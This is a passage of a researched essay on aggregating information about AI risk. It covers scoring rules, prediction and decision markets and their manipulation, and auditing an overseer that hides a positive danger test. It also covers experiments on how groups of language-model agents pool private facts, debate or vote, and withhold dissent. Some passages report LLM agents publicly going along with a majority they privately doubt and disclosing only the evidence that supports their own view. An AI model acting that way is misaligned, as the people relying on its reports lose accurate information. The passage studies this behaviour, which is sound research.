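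In practice, traders buy and sell shares from a computer program. A "yes" share pays 1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays 1 if it doesn't. If traders hold q₁ "yes" shares and q₂ "no" shares, the cost function is

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

and a trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price of a small purchase of "yes" shares is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

which always lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the market's probability. The sponsor chooses the liquidity, b. The larger it is, the more shares a trader must buy to move the price.

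Suppose b is 100, nobody has traded yet, and the price is 0.5. A trader who thinks the right probability is 0.8 buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 0.8. This takes about 138.6 shares (100 × ln 4) and costs about 91.6 (100 × ln 2.5). If the trader is right, the shares are worth 0.8 × 138.6 = 110.9 on average, for an expected profit of about 19.3. Buying more would reduce the expected profit, because each extra share would cost more than the 0.8 it is worth on average. Stopping earlier would mean passing up shares that cost less than 0.8.

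Now a second trader, who thinks 0.8 is too high, brings the price down to 0.6.

| | Price moves | Profit if yes | Profit if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 0.5 to 0.8 | 47.0 | −91.6 |
| Second trader | 0.8 to 0.6 | −28.8 | 69.3 |
| Sponsor | | −18.2 | 22.3 |

Each trader's profit is 100 times the change they made in the logarithmic score, as *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains. The sponsor's gain or loss depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many people trade in between. If n possible outcomes start at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln n. Here b is 100 and n is 2, so the limit is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. The limit holds even if traders are perfectly informed, as *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes.

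The logarithmic version also lets traders bet on how one question depends on another without changing the market's probabilities for the second question. For example, an expert on safeguards can bet that a release would be dangerous if the model has a certain harmful capability, without disturbing capability experts' estimate of how likely the model is to have it. Hanson proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property.

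The argument for honesty covers a trader who trades only once. Someone who can trade again may prefer to wait. In the earlier example of two nearly fair bits, Alice would earn almost nothing by trading on her bit first, but Bob could then infer it from the price and take nearly all the sponsor's money, so each would rather go second. Waiting is a problem when pieces of evidence are complements, but less so when they overlap, because someone else may move the price while a trader waits.

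### When nobody will see the answer

These payments can't be made until the outcome is known. Nobody will know for decades how much the Earth warms this century, and if an overseer blocks an AI model, people may never learn whether it was dangerous. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, avoids the need for an outcome by scoring each person's report against someone else's.

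Suppose A and B have each run an independent test, of the usual quality, on a model with a prior probability of danger of 0.2. If an overseer's result is positive, the probability that the other's is also positive is 0.5. If its result is negative, that probability is about 0.24. The organiser therefore treats a report of "positive" as a forecast that the other overseer will report "positive" with probability 0.5, treats a report of "negative" as the same forecast with probability 0.24, and applies the quadratic score. If B reports honestly, A does best to report honestly too, because lying would add about 0.07 to A's expected loss.

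But if B always says "negative" whatever its test showed, A also does best to say "negative" every time. This equilibrium is uninformative, yet each overseer loses only about 0.06 per report, compared with an average of 0.20 if both are honest.

One remedy is to use many similar tasks. The organiser pays overseers for agreeing about the same model and subtracts the rate at which their reports on different models agree. Honest overseers agree 68% of the time about the same model and 56% of the time about different ones, so they earn about 0.12 on average. Overseers who always say "negative" agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn nothing. However, two overseers could still base their reports on something easy to see, such as the length of the developer's documentation, and would then agree about each model for a reason unrelated to danger.

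The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose many overseers check a model with a weak test that flags 40% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Most will report "negative" even if the model is dangerous.

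| | Share who report "positive" | Average prediction of that share |
|---|---|---|
| Model is dangerous | 40% | 19% |
| Model is safe | 10% | 15% |

"Positive" is surprisingly common only when the model is dangerous, so the predictions can be used to detect a danger that a majority vote would miss. The payment encourages honesty because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people think it is. An overseer with a positive test expects 25% of the others to have one, while an overseer with a negative test expects only 14%. The overseer with the positive test therefore expects "positive" to be more common than the average prediction.

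Honesty is an equilibrium here too, but not the only one. If everyone ignored their tests and answered by tossing a coin, they would all correctly predict an even split. No answer would be surprisingly common, and no single overseer could earn more by being honest. The reasoning also assumes a common prior, which overseers B and C lack because their priors are 0.2 and 0.77. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that markets which settle without an observed outcome need the same assumption to elicit honest reports.

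### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

All these methods pay for beliefs, such as forecasts, which can be checked against outcomes. Outcomes can't be used to check a preference, such as A's choice to count a dangerous release as a loss of 9. Hanson has proposed a form of government, called futarchy, that treats values and beliefs separately. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described democracy as combining values and information. He would keep the way democracy combines values and replace the way it combines information.

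The manifesto *Futarchy* proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting from GDP and adding health, leisure, inequality or the environment. For each proposed policy, traders would bet on what welfare will be if the policy passes and if it fails. The organisers would refund bets whose condition isn't met. If the traders' estimate of welfare is clearly higher with the policy than without it, the policy would become law.

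The same rule could decide whether to release an AI model. Suppose a legislature adopts the plain sum of A's and B's utilities as its measure. The release threshold is then a probability of danger of about 0.27, as before, and traders estimate the probability. If they put it at 0.2, the model is released. A and B may still disagree about the measure, but they no longer have to settle both the measure and the probability of danger in the same vote.

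For decades Hanson found almost nobody willing to try such markets. In *Futarchy Details*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he reports that MetaDAO, an online organisation whose members govern it through software, had used them for key decisions for about a year. He also reports that a government health organisation abroad had been trying them.

### When forecasts decide what happens

The refunds create a problem that ordinary prediction markets don't have, because nobody can score a forecast about an option that the group rejects. Suppose a board must choose between two safeguards, X and Y, and will take the one with the higher price. Each price is the market's estimate of the probability that the safeguard would work. The price of X is 0.8, which is correct. The price of Y is 0.5, but one trader knows that it should be 0.75. If she moves it to 0.75, the board chooses X, the organisers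 refund the bets on Y, and she earns nothing. If she moves it to 0.81, the board chooses Y, the worse safeguard, and with a liquidity of 100 she expects a profit of 12. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that some kinds of decision market always allow this kind of manipulation, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem if the board always takes the option with the best forecast.

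Hanson finds it hard to take this seriously when many traders compete. Competition helps if others would profit from bets on X. In this example, though, a rival who knew the truth could profit by pushing Y's price down only as far as 0.8, because below that the board would switch to X and the rival would get a refund.

In the standard remedy, the board chooses at random a small part of the time, so that every option has some chance, and payments on unlikely options are scaled up to compensate. Suppose the board follows the prices 99% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. The less favoured option then has a chance of 0.005, so if the board chooses it, the organisers multiply all payments on it by 200. The trader now expects 13.1 from moving Y's price to 0.75 and 12 from moving it to 0.81, whichever safeguard the board is likely to choose, so she reports honestly.

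Making payments 200 times larger to keep reports honest raises the sponsor's greatest possible loss on the unlikely option from about 69 to about 13,900, and exposes traders to similarly large losses. Reducing the randomness raises these losses further. The board must also actually carry out choices it believes to be bad, and traders must believe that it will. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) calls this a hurdle even for loans and construction projects. A regulator seems very unlikely to release an AI model it thinks is dangerous because a random draw selected that option.

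Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid randomizing the decision by scoring forecasts against something the decision-maker will see whatever it decides. An overseer deciding whether to release a model could run its own test, keep the result sealed, and pay outside experts to predict it. The experts' payments then wouldn't depend on whether the model is released. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, agents trained this way performed about as well as a Bayesian with access to all their information. The method needs a test that is correlated with real danger, and an expert who knew of a flaw in the test would earn the most by predicting the flawed result.

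A price can reflect the reasons for a decision as well as its effects. Suppose the public thinks a model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, and everyone knows that A will release it only if A's private test is negative. Traders will then put the probability of danger, if A releases the model, at 0.06. If A treats this price as new evidence and combines it with its own negative test, it will count the test twice and arrive at 0.015. If A instead releases the model because of the price, without running the test, the probability of danger is still 0.2. Hanson proposes letting the market make the decision at a fixed time instead of advising someone who knows more. The decision then no longer depends on A's private information, though traders could still take approval as a sign of what other traders know.

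Forecasters may also care more about the decision than about their winnings. Suppose A will release a model if the market probability of danger is below 0.1, and the true probability is 0.2. If the market's liquidity is $100, a developer who pushes the price down to 0.09 expects to lose only about $5.70. To raise this expected loss to $57,000, the sponsor would have to risk about $693,000, and a developer with millions at stake might still accept that loss. Hanson expects such attempts to attract traders who profit by betting the other way. But traders who pushed the price back above 0.1 would stop the release and so lose that profit.

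Even when forecasts are accurate, members must still choose the welfare measure. If they disagree about its weights, they face the same problems of voting and bargaining, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people might decide the weights in practice. The choice also depends on members' beliefs. For example, a measure that counts accidents for only one year suits a legislator who expects harm to appear quickly, but it gives traders no reason to consider anything after that year.

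Traders will also approve proposals that raise the measure but harm something it leaves out. Hanson imagines an organisation that has raised $100 and measures its success by the capital people invest in it. Someone offers $1 more for 60% of the ownership. The offer raises the measure, so traders might approve it even though it robs the existing owners. He considers this the hardest problem he knows of, and suggests committing early to forbid certain kinds of redistribution.

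A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy objects that noise in the estimates would swamp the difference between two conditional prices in all but the very largest decisions. Hanson would approve a proposal only if a statistical model showed that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. This rule protects against random approvals, but many useful small reforms would presumably fail the test too.

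### Evidence from recent markets

Large prediction markets now produce plenty of data, but nearly all of it concerns forecasts that no decision depends on. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange. Prices were informative and became more accurate towards closing, but they showed a favourite–longshot bias, meaning that unlikely outcomes tended to be overpriced. This bias would make it harder for an overseer to use such prices to tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 3% risk.

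According to InGame, a gambling trade publication, a study by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that bettors on another exchange, Polymarket, predicted which companies would beat their earnings forecasts better than Wall Street analysts did. Political markets have a weaker record. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied markets on the 2024 American election, and Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* reports that the markets on niche questions were the least accurate. Markets with more trading were no more accurate once the researchers controlled for the type of question.

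In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Kalshi's spokesman disputed the study, arguing that calibration is the right test. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it without telling dangerous models from safe ones. If one model in five is dangerous, a forecaster who gives every model a 0.2 chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which Clinton and Huang used, also rewards forecasters for telling the two apart.

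The best evidence on manipulation comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). Rasooly and Rozzi took 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency they could then convert into charitable donations. They bet enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points in a randomly chosen third of the markets and to lower it by 5 points in another third. They left the rest alone.

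| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Other traders undid less than half of the change in two months. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, more activity, or a matching forecast on another site that traders could consult. A smaller experiment with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

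These markets were small, averaging 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A market on a technical question about one AI model might well be as small. Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest that the effects of their bets lasted because a 5-point change looked plausible, and that traders might have corrected a much larger one.

Manipulators can instead try to influence the event that a bet depends on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studied very short bets on the price of an asset and found that some traders bought or sold the asset just before settlement to make their bets pay. Santa Clara University's *Prediction markets news reporting and ethical stakes* describes bettors who pressed journalists to confirm or deny events. If money or policy depended on a count of AI accidents, some people would have a similar reason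 to influence what goes into the count.

Insiders pose a different problem, because their bets can make prices more accurate. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) draws on 435,672 settled markets. In one group, long-shot bets won 52% of the time, with a burst of successful ones in the last twelve hours. Luck would rarely produce this pattern, though it doesn't prove that anyone used secret information. An overseer's employee who bet on the result of an unpublished test would inform the public but breach the developer's confidence.

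Profitable exchanges do not necessarily produce the forecasts that a government needs. About 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is on sport, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). Anyone who wants a market on a dull but important question will probably have to sponsor it.

### Auditing overseer B

Overseer B, which wants A to release the model, can make its reports believable with a payment for accuracy or a penalty for lying. If A believes B, hiding a positive test gives B a 50% chance of a release worth 2, an average gain of 1.0.

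Suppose A uses the quadratic score to pay B for predicting the result of A's sealed test. Claiming a negative result costs B about 0.07 times the scale of the payment, so the scale must be above about 14 for this loss to outweigh the gain. The largest possible error would then have to cost B about seven times what the release is worth to it.

An audit may be cheaper. If an inspector detects a false report with probability q and B then suffers a penalty F, in the same units as its other utilities, lying is unprofitable only if

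q × F > 1

With a one-in-four chance of detection the penalty must exceed 4, and with a one-in-ten chance it must exceed 10. These thresholds apply if the inspector comes too late to stop the release. If detection also blocked the release, B would lose its gain when caught, so a penalty above 3 would be enough at a one-in-four chance.

The inspector should examine B's original test records rather than run the test again. When B has honestly reported a negative result, an independent repeat will come out positive about 24% of the time, so penalizing every mismatch would often punish B for an honest report. The inspector needs to check only negative reports, since B has no reason to invent a positive result.

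A reliable audit would give A the benefit of both tests, worth 0.16 to A, so A should accept any audit that costs it less. But B would lose 0.32 even before any audit costs, so B is unlikely to volunteer for an audit when A makes the decision. The penalty must also matter to B. If B is a public body, its staff may care less about paying a fine to another public body than about losing access to A's results or having the false report published.

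## How well people and language models pool what they know

Groups often fail to pool what they know, even when all their members want the same outcome and so have no reason to hide or distort evidence. Psychologists have studied this failure since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment with a design known as the hidden profile. Each member of a group receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, without knowing which are which. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining the private facts.

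Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, use a task in which four village leaders must agree where to evacuate. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, which has well-stocked hotels, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and that a mudslide has closed the walking trails there, though there is a driveway too. Each leader then has one private fact:

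- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together mean the bridge will flood, and the last two mean the tunnel is blocked, so the village should go to North Hill. The facts in each pair are complements, in the sense used earlier. The leader who knows about the river has little reason to bring it up until someone mentions the dam.

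Groups do poorly on hidden-profile tasks. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod covered 25 years of experiments with them. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report its main findings that groups talked much more about shared facts than about private ones, and were significantly less likely to find the right option than groups whose members all had every fact.

Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this. Suppose each of four members mentions each fact they hold with probability 0.3. A fact that all four hold comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, while a fact that only one holds comes up with probability 0.3. The chance that four such private facts all come up is below 1%. Even if members mention each fact with probability 0.8, that chance is only 41%.

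### People and language models on the same tasks

Li and colleagues gave three hidden-profile tasks to 96 people in groups of four, and to groups of four copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. The people voted, chatted for up to 15 minutes and voted again. Each earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if the whole group was correct, so nobody could gain by misleading the others. For comparison, some people and some copies of the model received all the facts at the start.

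| Share choosing the right option | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, so the shared facts misled both people and models, as intended. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and about 31% for GPT-4.1. The model used a complete set of facts better than people did, but was worse at assembling one. The comparison is rough because it covers only three tasks.

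To test more models, Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks. It contains the three tasks above, five adapted from earlier studies of people, and 57 that GPT-4.1 wrote. They chose those 57 from 200 candidates, keeping the tasks that copies of GPT-4.1 answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each copy had only its own facts.

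They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. On average, groups with distributed facts reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%. The best groups, all copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for one copy with all the facts. Discussion didn't help GPT-5-Nano. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy with all the facts reliably predicted how well its groups would do.

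Li and colleagues tested whether the groups failed because agents didn't mention their facts or because they didn't use what they heard. For 18 of the tasks, the researchers added everything each agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which shows that the models could use the facts once they had them.

The instructions may partly explain why the agents shared so little. They limited each message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that other agents had different information. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents this, accuracy on the original three tasks rose from 23.3% to 36.7%. When they told the agents to share everything, it rose to 46.7%, still well below the 73.3% that the model reached when given all the facts.

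Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents mostly did worse:

| Agents in the group | Tasks | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Performance should decline somewhat as groups grow, because larger groups have more private facts to bring out. If each fact comes up with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them do is 51% with three agents and 21% with seven. But the table is weak evidence about how quickly performance falls, because it covers only one model, with five tasks for each of the larger sizes, and groups of six did better than groups of five. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

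Li and colleagues had more success with a short protocol. For two rounds, each agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The protocol doesn't tell agents that their information differs. On the same 18 tasks, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The gains may be smaller on other tasks. Without the protocol, the two Gemini models had scored 55.0% and 39.4% on the full benchmark, and Li and colleagues don't explain why the models did so much worse on these 18 tasks.

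Appointing a critic is less reliable. On the three original tasks, telling one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%.

### Messages that carry enough information

Agents that communicate readily can still fail if they exchange the wrong information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent gives a 50% probability that the connector ordered matches the one that arrived, whatever it has seen. As with the two fair bits discussed earlier, the agents can find out whether the types match only by sharing what they know about each type, not their probabilities.

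Chu and Shen tested this on 60 orders that also specified capacity and temperature. They used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and one of Google's Gemma 4. Combining the agents' probabilities produced the right answer for 44 orders, while passing on the underlying facts produced the right answer for all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better forecasting would not have helped them.

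By contrast, probabilities were enough when three agents each had an independent sensor reading. Chu and Shen combined the Qwen agents' reports by multiplicative pooling and recovered the full-evidence probability for all 32 patterns of readings, as the theory predicts.

Asking a question first can also help. In another test, one agent had a table of 16 or 64 entries and another knew which entry mattered. The agents could exchange only 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the second agent asked for the entry it needed, both Qwen models got all 100 cases right. When the first agent had to send entries without knowing which one mattered, they got 74 right. Sending the whole table in a compact code that fit into 64 tokens worked as well as asking. With 1,024 entries and a larger message limit, though, the bigger Qwen model misread the complete table in 3 of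 25 cases until Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason.

### Debate or vote

Many researchers have tried to improve language models' answers by having several copies debate a question. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from the debate. Five copies of a model first answered each question separately. In each round of debate, they read one another's answers and could revise their own. After the debate, a majority vote decided the group's answer. Choi and colleagues compared this with a vote on the first answers.

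| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Five agents, two rounds of debate | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Five agents, five rounds of debate | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Voting alone had the highest average score for both models and used much less compute, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. For Qwen, voting's lead over two rounds of debate comes entirely from a set of arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Both methods average 73% on the other six benchmarks. For Llama, voting leads even without the arithmetic problems. Both are small models from 2024. Choi and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two of the benchmarks, where voting and the best debates scored almost the same.

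They explain the result with a simple model of belief. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to its share of the total count. In each round, the agent sees all five latest answers, including its own, and adds one to the count for each.

Suppose that every agent starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers it sees will be right, which brings its counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the probability at 0.6. If all five answers are right, the probability rises to 0.8, and if only one is, it falls to 0.4, but the average over all possible outcomes is still 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. The other copies draw their answers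 from the same belief as the agent itself, so on average their answers give it no new information about which answer is right.

The theorem assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears, which is true of identical copies that all hear each other. It also assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. This second assumption is strong, because people usually hope that a debater will notice a mistake in someone else's reasoning, and the theorem can't show that this never happens. Better evidence comes from the experiments, in which the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round.

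Debate can make a group's majority vote less accurate even when each agent's accuracy stays the same, because it removes the independence that the jury theorem relies on. Five independent agents that are each right with probability 0.6 produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If debate brings all five to the same answer without changing their individual accuracy, the group is right only 60% of the time.

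Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, treats the agents' answers as preferences and infers from Arrow's theorem that there is no optimal way to combine them. But answers to mathematics problems are beliefs, so we can compare methods of combining them by how often each method produces the right answer. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a best method by that standard.

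### Why the two findings are compatible

On HiddenBench, agents do much better when they talk in the right way, while Choi and colleagues found that talking added little to a vote. The results differ because HiddenBench agents have different facts, so one message can change what every other agent should think. Copies of a model that receive the same question already have the same facts. They differ only in their random errors, and a vote cancels many of these.

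Voting without discussion would fail badly on HiddenBench. Before discussion, the 15 models chose the right option only 8% to 22% of the time, because the same shared facts misled every agent, so the majority would be wrong too. If the agents told each other only which option they preferred, and counted these answers the way Choi and colleagues assume, their expected average accuracy would not rise.

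How a panel of AI overseers should reach a decision therefore depends on how the evidence is spread among them. If they have all read the same report, judging separately and then voting may work as well as a long discussion. If each has run a different test, they need to share their results before they vote.

### Confidence and variety

Copies with the same facts can still gain from debate if they give more weight to better answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer and to take the others' scores into account. In the counting example, suppose each right answer adds 2 to a count, because the agents giving it are more confident, and each wrong answer adds 1. Three right answers and two wrong ones then raise the counts from 3 and 2 to 9 and 4, and the agent's probability of being right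 rises from 0.6 to 0.69. Zhu and colleagues prove that beliefs drift towards the truth whenever agents tend to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The advantage disappears if the agents are most confident when they are wrong.

Their second change makes the opening answers more varied by drawing ten instead of five and keeping the five that differ most. This raised the chance that at least one opening answer was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models still have to pick out the correct answer during the debate, and having more wrong answers to choose from doesn't make that easier.

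With both changes, debate beat a majority vote on all eight benchmark scores that Zhu and colleagues report for each model, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. Ordinary debate often did worse than the vote. However, the changes required extra training and twice as many opening answers, and Zhu and colleagues tested only these two small models.

### Withheld dissent

Agents with private evidence may also keep quiet when a majority disagrees with them. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model what happens to a small minority of agents that have the right answer. The model uses three rates:

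- c is how often agents that disagree with the majority state its answer anyway.
- a is how often agents that do this also adopt the answer privately.
- γ is how often agents that speak their minds and meet disagreement move to the right answer, minus how often they move away from it.

In each round, the size of the minority is multiplied by about

1 + (1 − c)γ − ca

The minority grows if c, the rate at which agents withhold dissent, is below the critical rate γ / (γ + a), which is about 0.55 when γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5. With these values, if agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, the minority grows by 16% per round and can win over the group. If they withhold it 70% of the time, the minority shrinks by 17% per round and the error becomes permanent.

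Mansuri and colleagues measured these rates by giving nine language models hidden-profile tasks. They recorded what each agent told the group and also asked it the same question privately, promising that nobody would see the reply. They don't claim that the private reply is what a model really believes. Agents withheld dissent less when instructed to answer honestly and more when instructed to value cohesion. Discussion improved accuracy less in groups whose withholding rate was further above their critical rate. The agents had no conflicting aims, so their withholding differs from the strategic silence of overseers who want different decisions.

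Models that reason at length before answering withheld less dissent, but they more readily adopted the majority's answer in private and tended to disclose only the evidence that supported their own view. Turning their reasoning off made discussion more useful. Mansuri and colleagues also set how often four models withheld dissent. When they made agents always go along with the majority, nearly all the benefit of discussion vanished. When they made agents always state their own answer, only gpt-4o-mini improved, because the other three, including Google's recent gemini-3.8-flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. Telling newer models to be candid may therefore do little.

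### Choosing who speaks next

Babu and colleagues use a controller to run the discussion. It tracks how confident the agents are, how much they disagree and whether recent messages contained anything new. It can then prompt an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or offer a fact that no agent has mentioned. It sends requests for facts to whichever agent has spoken least.

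On HiddenBench tasks, groups of agents averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models when a controller with simple fixed rules was used, and 26% when the agents just took turns. Single agents given all the facts averaged about 70%. Newer models can also fail to pool facts. Groups of copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the 12 models, released in 2026, scored 43% when they took turns and 100% with the controller, while a single copy with all the facts scored 95%.

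Babu and colleagues also add a statistical check that limits how far each of the controller's choices can fall short of the best available next step, by their own measure of a good discussion. The check doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and it takes a lot of computation because the system must try every possible step before taking one. The same rules without the check averaged 84% across 15 models, so the check doesn't seem to be what makes the method work. Removing the requests to quiet agents reduced accuracy more than removing any other kind of request.

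HiddenBench suits this method well because most of its tasks give each agent exactly one private fact, which is always relevant, so calling on the quietest agent is almost certain to turn up something useful. An overseer with hundreds of test results, most of them irrelevant, would be harder to question. On a second set of tasks, about planning group trips, the best controller raised average accuracy only from 50% to 67%. Single agents with all the facts scored 37% on these tasks, and only groups that voted without talking did worse. Giving one model every fact at once doesn't ensure that it will combine them, and a discussion that brings them up one at a time can do better.

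## What AI developers and overseers share today

In the running example, overseers A and B each test the AI model themselves. Real overseers depend more on the company that built the model, because it holds most of the evidence. They know what the company chooses to tell them, what it must report by law, and what they can learn by testing a version it gives them. As of December 2026, most of this exchange is voluntary, and overseers can seldom check whether the company has left something out.

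### Between developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as a way to make a model ignore its rules
- threats, such as a group that is trying to steal a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon

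The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) explains the terms for sharing. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. The brief mentions no deadline for sharing and no audit that would show one member that another had withheld something. It reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms but describes none of them, so outsiders can't check that claim from the brief.

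The agreement probably works best where the members' interests coincide. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, so a company that warns its rivals loses little and can expect warnings in return. A company has less reason to tell them that its unreleased model has a dangerous new capability, because that would also reveal how far ahead it is. Governments are not part of the agreement for now, though the Forum is exploring how to share information with them.

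The brief also separates three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | continuously | after an incident, within a set time | as soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who tells whom | companies, researchers and governments tell each other | usually a company tells an authority | depends on the incident |
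| Purpose | to learn and prevent harm | to let the authority oversee safety | to contain and repair the damage |

Suppose an AI developer finds that a certain kind of message gets past its safeguards. Warning other developers is information sharing. If criminals use the flaw to disrupt a hospital, notifying a regulator is incident reporting, while blocking the messages and helping the hospital recover is incident response.

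The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. It thinks near misses belong in the first channel, because companies would tell each other less if sharing a near miss also created a duty to report it to a regulator. Overseer B hid its positive test for a similar reason: A would have acted on it. The Forum also warns that a regulator that receives too many trivial reports may miss a serious one. Both arguments are reasonable, but they come from a body whose members would have to do the reporting. If companies share near misses only with each other, a regulator will see only the accidents that actually happen.

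### What government testers receive

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out any licensing requirement. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the order doesn't mention testing and gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies. The government's own testing centre, CAISI, has separate agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It isn't clear whether the two arrangements will be connected.

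Early access lets a government run its own tests, as A and B did, instead of relying entirely on what a company reports. But the government needs enough staff and computing power to use the time well. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

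Several governments also compare testing methods through a network of public institutes, which they founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The network has ten members and does not include China. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

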